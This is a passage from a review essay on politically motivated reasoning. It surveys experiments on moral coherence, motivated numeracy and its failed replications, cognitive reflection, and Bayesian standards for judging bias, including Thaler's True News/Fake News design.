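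In a well-known 1992 experiment on blame, the psychologist Mark Alicke asked participants about a traffic accident involving a young man who was hurrying home to hide something from his parents. Participants thought he had done more to cause the accident if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present. Liu and colleagues count this as moral coherence, because disapproval of the man seems to have changed a belief about causation. But participants might reasonably have guessed that a man with cocaine to hide would drive more recklessly.

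Two other explanations also don't require participants to have wanted the facts to fit their moral views. An essay against the death penalty may have reminded them of news stories about innocent people on death row, which would then have affected their estimates. Or, because they answered the same questions before and after reading a one-sided essay, they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly.

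A better experiment could separate some of these possibilities by asking about several consequences, including some that a moral argument gives no evidence about, such as whether executing a prisoner costs more than keeping one for life. If readers were drawing reasonable inferences, only their beliefs about the relevant consequences should change, but if they wanted morality and results to agree, their beliefs about the irrelevant ones should change too. The experiment could also ask the second set of questions several days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

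The judgment of the act may also be less fixed than the theory assumes. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 musicians. In one version the man was Black and the musicians belonged to the New York Philharmonic, and in the other he was White and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice the White man, and tended to cite the principle that killing is never justified only when sparing the Black man. Conservatives were more evenhanded in this experiment, but in another study they forgave unintended civilian deaths more readily when the American military caused them than when the Iraqi military did.

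If people choose their principles to suit the outcome they prefer, then some who say that a practice is "wrong in itself" had a general dislike of it first, and both their moral principle and their factual belief could come from that dislike. The survey has this problem, but the essay experiment avoids it because it started by giving people a moral argument.

### Asking about values before asking about facts

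In *Motivated political reasoning*, the economists Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) used a milder intervention. They had some participants think about their moral views, without trying to change them, before answering factual questions. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans in January 2020, and the main comparison involves 760 of them. One group of 375 judged how likely six factual statements were to be true. Another group of 385 first said how far they agreed with six moral statements on the same subjects, then judged the same factual statements.

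| Subject | Moral statement, in brief | Factual statement, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | People should be free to move between countries | Free movement of labor benefits every country's economy |
| Animal welfare | Eating animals is wrong | Animals feel less pain than humans do |
| Gender equality | Policymakers should pursue gender equality | Discrimination is the main reason women earn less |
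| Abortion | Abortion should be legal | Women suffer more distress after an abortion than after a miscarriage |
| Prostitution | Prostitution should be illegal | Liberal prostitution laws make human trafficking easier |
| Same-sex marriage | Gay couples should have equal rights | Societies with same-sex marriage are happier |

The researchers chose factual statements on which scientists have no clear consensus. They scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores always indicating beliefs that support the usual left-wing position.

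Overall, the factual beliefs of participants who had seen the moral statements did not differ significantly from those of participants who had not, but left-leaning and right-leaning participants shifted in opposite directions. Among those who had not seen the statements, left-leaning participants scored 0.27 points higher than right-leaning participants. Among those who had, the gap was 0.47 points. Left-leaning participants who saw the statements scored a little under 0.1 points higher than those who did not, while right-leaning participants who saw them scored a little over 0.1 points lower.

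An increase of 0.2 points on a five-point scale is small, but it is three-quarters as large as the initial gap. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.33. The increase was somewhat larger, around 0.3 points, when Barron and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, or Clinton voters with Trump voters. These comparisons are a useful check because the survey company had recorded party and vote separately, whereas participants had placed themselves on the left-right scale after the experiment, when the moral questions might have affected their answer.

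Barron and colleagues also predicted that the moral questions would change the overall distribution of beliefs, and would spread beliefs out most on the subjects where people's values differed most. Neither happened. They had correctly predicted in advance that the gap between left and right would widen, but had not specified the regression they used to test this. Since only one of the three predictions succeeded, and there was some freedom in the analysis, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the exact figure.

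The experiment also gave some participants other reasons to distort their answers. One group knew they would next decide how much of a small sum to give to related charities, so doubting the relevant facts could have given them an excuse to donate little. Another group knew that someone else would see their answers before deciding how much to donate. Neither situation changed people's beliefs in the predicted way, and the second didn't widen the gap between left and right. Barron and colleagues take this as a sign that people answered honestly. This is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't pay anyone for accuracy, and participants could still have given their side's answer without believing it.

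### Values or party?

This experiment directly shows that people moved toward the beliefs of their political side, not that values change factual beliefs. Barron and colleagues suspect that conformity explains the shift. If people had simply wanted their values and beliefs to agree, they argue, beliefs might have become more extreme across the whole sample. The shift appeared only when the sample was divided by politics, which they take to suggest that people were conforming to their own side.

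That argument is not decisive, because values and politics are closely related. If Republicans became more attached to conservative values and Democrats to liberal ones, and each adjusted their factual beliefs to match, the two sides would move apart even if no one thought about a party. None of the statements mentioned a party or its position. But as Barron and colleagues acknowledge, a question about whether abortion should be legal reminds most Americans of politics even when it names no party.

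People who disagree with their own party, such as Republicans who want abortion to be legal, could show whether values or party drives the effect. If values drive it, asking these Republicans about abortion should push their factual beliefs toward the liberal position, whereas if party drives it, their beliefs should move toward the conservative one. The design can't test this because the comparison group never stated its values, so nobody knows which of its Republicans supported legal abortion. Asking every participant about their values some weeks beforehand would have solved the problem, as would adding a third group that answered questions about party instead of values.

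For now, the result fits moral coherence and identity protection about equally well. It also fits an explanation based on memory, in which the moral question reminds people of facts they have heard about the issue, and liberals and conservatives have mostly heard different facts.

### A duty to believe

All of these accounts, like Kunda's, imply that people would reject the influence of their values on their beliefs if they noticed it. But some people may think that morality should affect what they believe.

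Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, gave each of 839 American adults one of six stories in which the evidence supported one belief and a moral consideration favored another. In one story, a student named Adam hears that police have found cocaine in the room of his childhood friend John. John asks Adam to trust him, but further evidence suggests that John is guilty. Participants estimated the probability that an impartial AI with all of Adam's information would assign to John's innocence, then said what Adam ought to believe.

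Across the six stories, participants judged on average that the evidence made the morally preferable belief 31% likely to be true, but said that the character ought to consider it 41% likely. Just over half said that the character should be more optimistic than the evidence warranted. The difference was largest for a newlywed who learns that most similar marriages end in divorce, where the averages were 49% and 68%. It was only five points for Adam, but his case is more telling because his belief cannot change whether the cocaine was John's, while a newlywed's confidence may help the marriage last.

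Cusimano and Lombrozo distinguish two ways in which morality could justify such a belief. It could lower the standard of evidence, so that a loyal friend needs less proof of innocence than a stranger would. Or it could itself be a reason for the belief, whatever the evidence. They found signs of both. Participants thought the evidence allowed the character to be slightly more optimistic than the AI (54% against 50%) but no more pessimistic. And 17% of all participants recommended a belief outside the range they had just described as consistent with the evidence. Two further studies, in which participants judged beliefs other people had already formed, supported the same conclusions.

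In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), the same two psychologists reported that people also make this allowance for themselves. Participants who held a morally desirable belief often recognized that moral considerations had influenced them, and still thought they had reasoned as they should. Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" therefore does not cover every case. Pointing out the influence of values to people who already recognize it would tell them nothing new.

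It is uncertain how far this carries over to political disputes. In these stories, the moral concern is about the belief itself, since it may be disloyal to think a friend guilty or disrespectful to judge a stranger by statistics. The moral argument in the death penalty essays was about executions, and believing that executions deter murder does not obviously wrong anyone. Some opponents of torture may still feel it is shameful even to consider whether torture works, which would give them a moral reason to avoid the evidence as well as the practice.

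## Are better reasoners more polarized?

If people disagree about facts because the evidence is hard to follow, those who can follow it best should disagree least. Kahan and colleagues call this the "science comprehension thesis". If it is right, schools could narrow political disputes by teaching more science and mathematics. But someone who reasons well may also find better arguments for what their group already believes, so greater skill could drive people further apart.

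### Surveys of science literacy

Surveys of the American public suggest that better reasoners are more polarized. In 2012 Kahan and another group of colleagues reported that people with more science literacy and numeracy were more divided over the risks of climate change. Numeracy is the ability and disposition to reason correctly with numbers, which researchers measure with a short test. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found that people with more education and science literacy held more polarized beliefs on several controversial scientific topics. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* cites both results as support for the view that people reason "like lawyers rather than scientists".

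These correlations do not show that people use their skill to defend their side. As with the Pew survey, news sources could explain part of the pattern, since people who know a lot of science probably also read more news and know better which positions each party holds.

Guessing could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose that 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives believe a claim about the climate, at every level of scientific knowledge. If half of the less knowledgeable people on each side answer the survey at random, 65% of the less knowledgeable liberals and 35% of the less knowledgeable conservatives will appear to believe the claim. The gap will look like 30 points among less knowledgeable people and 60 among knowledgeable people, even though knowledge has not polarized anyone.

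An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same unfamiliar evidence and checking whether they interpret it correctly.

### A table that misleads most readers

Kahan and colleagues built their experiment around a small table of invented results. In one version, a city government is considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and researchers have compared cities that recently passed such a ban with cities that have none. Yu and Opfer (2024) give the figures in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Participants saw only the four counts and had to work out what the last two columns here show.

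| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | All cities | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether crime was more likely to fall, or more likely to rise, in cities with a ban than in cities without one. The correct answer is that it was more likely to fall, because crime rose in about 75% of the cities with a ban and about 84% of the others.

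Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75, see that crime rose in most cities with a ban, and conclude that bans are linked to more crime. This ignores the cities without a ban, where increases were even more common. Others compare 223 with 107 and see that crime rose in more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one. But the table includes more than twice as many cities with a ban, so that comparison mostly reflects the sizes of the two groups. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

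They made a second version by swapping the headings "increased" and "decreased". The arithmetic is identical, but the correct answer is now that crime was more likely to increase in cities with a ban. Two other versions used the same numbers to describe patients who had or had not tried a new cream for skin rashes, a subject on which the parties have no position. Each participant saw only one of the four tables.

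A reader can interpret the handgun table correctly and still doubt that bans reduce crime. The researchers in the story did not randomly assign bans to cities, and the difference between 75% and 84% is modest. By a standard statistical test, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in twenty even if bans had no effect.

### Effort only when the easy answer is unwelcome

The survey firm YouGov recruited the 1,111 participants, all American adults, in the spring of 2013. They answered an average of 3.7 of the nine numeracy questions correctly. Across all four tables, 59% chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Even in the more numerate half of the sample, only 48% read the skin cream table correctly. Among the top tenth, who had answered at least seven numeracy questions correctly, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% did so with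 the handgun ban table.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin cream table, but a large difference to how they read the handgun table. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people well to the left with people well to the right. Those with high numeracy (seven correct answers) were 45 percentage points more likely to read the handgun table correctly when the right answer fit their side's views than when it conflicted with them. For those with low numeracy (three correct answers), the difference was 25 points.

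The gap was wider among numerate people because numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited their side. In those cases, high numeracy raised the chance of finding the answer by 21 percentage points for conservative Republicans and 32 for liberal Democrats. When the correct answer did not suit their side, high numeracy added only 3 points for conservative Republicans and 11 for liberal Democrats, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero.

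Kahan and colleagues explain this with the theory of motivated numeracy, which holds that numerate people use their skill selectively and so become more polarized than others on contested facts. For example, a numerate liberal might glance at the table above and think that bans go with more crime. This is unwelcome, so she looks again, works out the rates and finds the correct answer. If the headings are swapped, the same quick look suggests that bans go with less crime, so she is satisfied and stops there, with the wrong answer. A less numerate liberal who sees the first table may be just as unhappy with the apparent result, but cannot find the mistake.

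The results also count against the simpler explanation that everyone just chose their party's usual answer without reading the table. If they had, less numerate participants would have been right as often as more numerate ones whenever that answer was correct, but they were right much less often.

Unexpectedly, people in the middle of both the political and numeracy scales were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table linked bans with more crime than when it linked them with less. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective. So expectations about guns probably affected how people read the table, apart from any effect of party.

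The central estimate is also imprecise. The polarization gap was 20 points larger for people with high numeracy than for people with low numeracy, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. If a quarter of the sample saw each table, only about 28 people from the most numerate tenth saw each handgun version, or roughly 14 on each side of politics. The model used the whole sample, but there was little direct evidence about the most numerate people, who matter most to the theory.

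Kahan and colleagues nevertheless argue that better science education, though valuable for other reasons, cannot be expected to end these disputes, because citizens are "too rational", rather than too irrational, at extracting what matters in their daily lives. They also reject handing policy decisions to experts insulated from politics. Instead, they propose keeping factual questions from becoming symbols of group loyalty.

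### A larger test finds no effect of numeracy

The first attempts by other researchers to repeat the experiment were easy to dismiss. Ballarini and Sloman, for example, did not find motivated numeracy in a sample of students. In a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, the psychologist Mark Brandt pointed out that the sample had only 66 students, 1% of them conservative. That is too few conservatives to show how numeracy affects them. Each student also solved several problems, whereas Kahan's participants solved one.

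Kahan and Ellen Peters, a co-author of the original study, made a similar argument about failed replications in general. They said a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, not a small sample of the people who are easiest to recruit.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed the experiment in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet that objection. Their sample of 2,355 Americans was twice as large as the original and came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects people by random sampling. One of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The tables contained the same four numbers as in the original study.

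Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political identity (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5 points). More numerate participants also did better, but numeracy helped them as much when the answer didn't suit their identity as when it did. The estimated difference was almost exactly zero, whereas the motivated numeracy hypothesis predicts that the accuracy gap widens as numeracy increases.

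The results for gun control, the original topic, were even less favorable to the theory. A congenial answer raised accuracy by 19 points among participants with below-average numeracy, but by only 2 points among those with above-average numeracy. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that was not statistically significant either. With about 470 people per topic, none of these separate results is reliable. Together, though, they give no reason to think that motivated numeracy was present on most topics and that one exception hid it in the average.

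The 9.3-point figure is not directly comparable with Kahan's 25 and 45 points because it is an average across participants and topics, whereas Kahan's figures are predictions for people well to the left or right. The studies were also nine years apart and asked different questions about gun control. Stagnaro and colleagues give gun deaths as an example of an outcome, while Kahan's participants read about crime. Any of these differences might change the size of an effect, but none obviously explains why the extra polarization among numerate people would disappear completely.

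### Why researchers count the replications differently

Stagnaro and colleagues counted one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Three years earlier, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, had described four successful replications. One was by Kahan and Peters themselves, with 1,596 people, and another was an Australian study of climate change.

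Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "motivated numeracy." Connor and colleagues say they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect," using the term for the advantage of congenial answers, but they found no greater polarization among numerate participants. The original definition requires that greater polarization, so Stagnaro and colleagues count the same paper as a failure. Some of the other successes on Connor's list may also meet only the looser definition.

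Later papers also disagree about the largest replication, Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which had about 3,000 participants. Stagnaro and colleagues call its findings mixed. Yu and Opfer call it a failure, because it found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen the influence of ideology. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite it as support for the finding that people are more likely to reach the correct answer when it suits their ideology. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, are probably the best guide, since Persson also worked on the replication. They say it failed to find evidence that people with more reasoning ability are more biased.

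It is more useful to ask separately, for each study, whether people read tables more accurately when the data support their views and whether this difference grows with numeracy.

| Study | Participants | Contested subject | More accurate on congenial tables? | Larger difference among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Handgun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration policy | Yes | No |
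| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five policies | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans | Handgun ban | Yes | Not by political identity |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 1,978 people in the UK, in two experiments | Muslim prayer rooms | Yes | No |

Connor and colleagues' study is a weak test of the second question. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but could afford fewer than half that many. Participants averaged 5.4 correct answers on a seven-question numeracy test, which leaves little room to distinguish good reasoners from very good ones. They also all spent ten minutes researching their assigned topic online before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it.

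The COVID-19 study is more surprising because it found no partisan difference. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Maguire and colleagues showed Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well. Only about 110 Democrats and Republicans saw each version of the table on any one topic, so a 10-point difference on a single topic could easily have gone undetected. But the researchers still found no sign of politically motivated reasoning when they combined the four topics.

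The researchers may have misjudged what each side wanted to hear about the vaccine. They expected Democrats to welcome evidence of side effects because prominent Democrats had expressed distrust of a vaccine approved under President Trump. But the parties' positions on masks and lockdowns were clearer, and the tables on those topics showed no partisan difference either.

Maguire and colleagues did find that people relied on what they already believed. One of their tables addressed a nonpolitical question, whether a dry cough is more common with COVID-19 than with seasonal flu. 86% of participants concluded that it was, regardless of what the table showed. A strong expectation can evidently lead people to misread a table even when no group loyalty is at stake.

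Yu and Opfer found that such expectations may play a role in motivated numeracy itself. Numeracy did not increase the influence of political identity in their study. But when participants were grouped by the opinions they had given beforehand about gun control or the skin cream, more numerate people did better than less numerate people only on tables that confirmed their opinion. The pattern was similar for both topics. Yu and Opfer suggest that motivated numeracy may protect people's prior beliefs in general, or may reflect overconfidence among people who are good with numbers.

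There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis, and their data have some odd features. On two of the four tables, more numerate participants were less accurate than others, which none of these theories predicts. With the skin cream, people were right 37% of the time when the table agreed with their opinion and 61% of the time when it did not. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same interaction between numeracy and prior beliefs in a larger and more representative sample, and did not find it.

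The effect might still exist for particular topics. Yu and Opfer describe Swedish research in which numerate people were less biased than others about refugees and crime, but more biased about whether gender quotas affect companies' profits. If so, numeracy widens some disputes and narrows others. But researchers who test many topics will find a few such differences by chance, and nobody has shown how to predict which topics will produce them.

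### Making the correct answer easier to see

Kahan's explanation depends on the table being difficult. People can stop at a convenient wrong answer only if the correct one takes some work to find. Making the table easier should therefore reduce the bias.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in Britain with a table showing whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They measured ideology with a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which covers obedience, tradition and the punishment of wrongdoers. Their main analyses compared only people with unusually high or low scores, about 320 in each experiment. All participants solved the problem first without help and then with help.

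In the first experiment, the help was a paragraph that explained the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages into the table itself, next to the raw numbers. Accuracy rose from 51% to 72%, and much of the bias disappeared. These are the results for people who saw the prayer room table in the second experiment:

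| Authoritarianism score | What the table showed | % correct without help | % correct with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Extremism more likely to increase (congenial) | 64 | 64 |
| High | Extremism more likely to decrease (uncongenial) | 31 | 62 |
| Low | Extremism more likely to decrease (congenial) | 66 | 87 |
| Low | Extremism more likely to increase (uncongenial) | 47 | 74 |

The advantage of the congenial table fell from 33 points to 2 among people with high scores, and from 19 points to 13 among people with low scores. The percentages had been available in the first experiment too, but participants had to find them in a paragraph of text. This suggests that most people will accept an uncongenial result if they can see it at a glance, but will not make the effort to find it. It also fits Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion they want when they cannot make a reasonable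 case for it.

The result needs replication. Only 171 people in the main analysis saw this table, and no comparison group solved the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A third of the people with high scores still chose the wrong answer to the congenial table, which suggests that many were not paying much attention or preferred to repeat their first answer.

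Other attempts have improved accuracy without reducing bias. Yu and Opfer drew the results as two lines of equal length, each colored to show the share of cities where crime rose and the share where it fell. People who saw the lines were right 56% of the time, compared with 43% for those who saw the table, but the lines did not reduce the influence of prior opinions. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which simpler numbers made the problems easier, but people still did better when the correct answer fit their views, by almost as much as with the harder numbers.

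So clearer presentation reliably helps people read evidence, though it doesn't consistently bring opposing sides closer together. Public health agencies and journalists could easily use percentages instead of raw counts, and they have good reason to, even if the effect on partisanship turns out to be small.

### Does it help to think twice?

Besides numeracy, good reasoning includes cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. Connor and colleagues' questionnaire included a typical test question: if a runner passes the person in second place, what place is the runner in? Many people think of first place, but the correct answer is second.

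Reflection might be more relevant than numeracy to political bias, because tests of reflection measure whether people check their first impressions. Kahan reported in 2013 that people who scored higher on such a test were more likely than others to accept or reject evidence according to their politics. The evidence in that study was not numerical, so its result does not depend on the handgun table.

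Most research on false news headlines has pointed the other way. According to *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of the field, Pennycook and Rand found that people who think more analytically are better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suit their politics. Ross and colleagues studied 1,973 people and found no sign that analytical thinkers were more willing to share messages that favored their own side. But the review also mentions a study by Calvillo and Smelter that found the opposite.

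These studies' findings may conflict because they use different material. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* points out that the evidence that reflection helps comes mainly from sensational, human-interest stories, while the evidence that it increases bias comes from arguments about policy. A moment's thought often shows that a sensational story is implausible, but it is much less likely to settle whether a tax cut will create jobs, and it gives a committed partisan time to think of objections.

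In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in the UK to rate political and nonpolitical news messages, and measured their cognitive reflection and their inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Participants favored messages that matched their ideology, and neither ability seemed to influence this tendency much. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to go with slightly less bias than with more, while the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

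This is evidence against the idea that reflective people are generally more biased, but only weak evidence that reflection protects them from bias. It is also a correlation across people, so an experiment that taught some participants to reflect more would better test whether reflection changes people's judgment.

### What this means for education and for the surveys

Across these studies, the advantage for congenial evidence has held up much better than motivated numeracy. The advantage was about 9 points in the most representative sample, and most other teams have found it too, although the COVID-19 study shows that it does not appear on every subject that divides the parties. Motivated numeracy has not held up as a general rule, because the original finding was imprecise and the study best designed to confirm it did not find the effect.

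This makes education look more useful than Kahan and colleagues suggested, but not a cure for polarization. Suppose people read congenial tables correctly 49% of the time and uncongenial ones 40% of the time. If a statistics course raised these figures to 69% and 60%, both sides would be right much more often, but the nine-point gap between them would remain. Stagnaro and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern, although the study compared people who already differed in numeracy and did not teach anyone.

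Surveys find that people with more science literacy are more divided over the climate, which is hard to explain if better reasoners are not more biased when they read a new table. The results may differ because the table task measures how people handle a single piece of evidence in a minute or two, while a survey measures opinions they have formed over years. Even a constant bias could have a larger total effect on people who read more, because they would apply it more often.

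People who read more also have more chances to learn from different sources. Maguire and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and others that found a strong correlation between Americans' skepticism about COVID-19 and the news outlets they preferred. If differences in news sources explain the survey results, polarization should rise much less with science literacy among people who follow the same news. The sources people follow also affect what they expect a table to show, and someone with good reason to expect one result may lean toward it without wanting it to be true.

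## Is this bias, or reasonable updating from different starting points?

In most experiments on contested facts, people with different values judged the same scientist, protest or table of data differently. But they started with different beliefs, and a person who reasons well takes earlier beliefs into account. To tell bias from good reasoning, researchers need a standard for how far someone should change their beliefs in response to evidence, and most use Bayes' rule.

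### How two people can diverge under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express a person's prior, which is how probable they think the claim is before seeing a new piece of evidence. The posterior odds express how probable they should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave the person's belief unchanged.

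Suppose a report concludes that a chemical is dangerous. Before reading it, a doubter put the chance of danger at 20% and a believer put it at 80%.

| Reader | Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter who trusts the report | 20% | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Believer who trusts the report | 80% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 92% |
| Doubter who distrusts the report | 20% | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.083 | 8% |

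If both readers use a ratio of 3, both become more confident that the chemical is dangerous, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 49. If the doubter instead uses a ratio of 1/3 while the believer still uses 3, the doubter's estimate falls, the believer's rises, and the gap grows to more than 80 points. Either result can occur even if neither reader wants the chemical to be safe or dangerous.

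But the doubter must be unusually distrustful. Someone who thinks the report is worthless should use a ratio of 1 and stay at 20%. To fall to 8%, the doubter must think its authors are more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. That is a strange view of a national academy of sciences, though it might be a fair view of a company that spreads rumors about a rival's products.

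Even people who agree about the evidence can seem to polarize. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines several Democrats and Republicans who read a study of climate change and all give it a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning they think its findings are three times as likely if humans are the main cause as if they aren't. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 33% to 60% confident that humans are the main cause. Rita, a Republican, goes from 1% to 3%. A survey that only counts believers would show one more among Democrats and no more among Republicans. Another Republican, Ron, has read the study before and already allowed for it, so he rightly doesn't change his estimate.

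Kahan locates the bias in the likelihood ratio, the weight a person gives a piece of evidence. In politically motivated reasoning, as he defines it, people set that weight by whether accepting the evidence would bring their beliefs into line with their group's. Confirmation bias looks similar from outside, but there people set the weight by whether the evidence fits what they already believe. Kahan grants that both habits are consistent with Bayes' rule, which only specifies how to use a likelihood ratio once people have one. He therefore adds the requirement that the ratio come from criteria aimed at the truth.

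### Two studies of the death penalty

In the best-known experiment in this field, in 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, half supporters of capital punishment and half opponents. Each student read about one study that found capital punishment had a deterrent effect and one that found it had none. The researchers varied which method was paired with which result, so that neither result always came with the better method. Students rated the study that agreed with them as stronger, and both sides said they were more convinced than before.

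The ratings alone do not show bias. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder, and an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance. Both assume that half of all studies are sound and report the truth, while the other half report either result at random. A new study finds no deterrence. By Bayes' rule, the supporter should now think there is a 29% chance that the study is sound, and the opponent should think there is a 62% chance. The supporter's estimate is lower because they thought a sound study was unlikely to find no deterrence.

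The increase in confidence is harder to excuse. Under the same assumptions, the new study has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for both people, so the supporter should fall from 80% to 57% and the opponent from 20% to 8%. A second study of equal quality with the opposite result should then bring both back to where they began, so mixed evidence should not push them further apart.

This is also the weakest part of the experiment. Kahan points out that the researchers relied on students' own reports that their views had strengthened. The students had just stated their opinions on a contentious subject, so they may have felt some pressure to deny that a few pages could change their minds.

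### Separating political bias from prior beliefs

Later experiments mostly vary whether a piece of evidence suits each group, then compare how the groups judge it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, explain that this still leaves the cause unclear because people's political identities are correlated with their specific beliefs and with what they have read. When researchers make a result uncongenial, they usually also make it surprising, and even a person who cares only about accuracy may trust a surprising result less.

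Kahan responds by looking for cases where the two explanations predict different things, such as a subject so new that people have no opinion about it. Nanotechnology is one example. Confirmation bias doesn't clearly explain why people would divide along political lines after reading about such a subject, yet experiments have found that they do. This is decent evidence against a narrow form of confirmation bias. But people who have never heard of nanotechnology may still have honest general beliefs about how often new industries turn out to be harmful, which they can apply to it.

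Another problem with asking people to rate evidence is that their ratings may not reflect what they go on to believe. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which participants read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research less favorably than other participants, but they still became substantially more worried about getting the disease.

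Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs before and after the evidence, and compared the change with what Bayes' rule required. In their first study, 501 American adults judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half favored Democrats and half Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each judgment, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times out of three. They later judged every statement again. By Bayes' rule, someone who began at 60% and saw "true" should have moved to 75%.

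People who did better on a test of cognitive reflection ended up closer to the correct figure. The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.20 between test scores and average distance from that figure, and much weaker (−0.06) when the researchers measured distance as a ratio. A second study with 1,004 people gave similar results. Its participants also estimated how reliable the signals were, and on average they updated less than their own estimates required.

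Neither study found much political bias. Reflective people did respond somewhat more to congenial signals, relative to uncongenial ones, than unreflective people did. But in the first study this was mainly because unreflective people updated too much on uncongenial signals and too little on congenial ones.

These results count against the idea that partisans, especially clever ones, cannot update fairly. They are weaker evidence against Kahan's claim, because the bias he describes had little chance to appear in either study. In the first, the researchers supplied the likelihood ratio. In the second, they took each person's own estimate of it as given, so a bias in that estimate would not have counted as a departure from the benchmark. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that the statements were also less divisive than gun control or affirmative action.

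### A message that should change nobody's mind

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) let participants judge for themselves what to trust, but removed any honest reason for partisans to differ. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For example, the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and participants had to estimate the figure for 2016. They were asked for the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

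Each participant then saw a message saying that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants had to estimate how likely it was to be from True News.

If someone guesses 50 and then reads that the answer is greater, the message came from True News if the answer is above 50 and from Fake News if it is below 50. The person considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message is no evidence about which source sent it. This holds for any guess, so the different starting beliefs of Republicans and Democrats don't matter. But a Republican may like reading that murder rose more than expected under Obama, and a Democrat may dislike it.

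Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 and analyzed the answers of 987 people, of whom 897 preferred one party to the other. The questions covered nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. On average, people thought congenial messages were 9 percentage points more likely than uncongenial ones to come from True News, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. People trusted congenial messages about 4 points more, and uncongenial messages about 5 points less, than messages about neutral subjects such as the latitude of the center of the United States. A preregistered replication a year later reproduced the main results.

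The messages also affected beliefs about the facts. The half of participants who could revise their guesses followed congenial messages more often than uncongenial ones. They were also more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the average guess than one that moved them toward it. So people can polarize a little in response to messages that give them no information.

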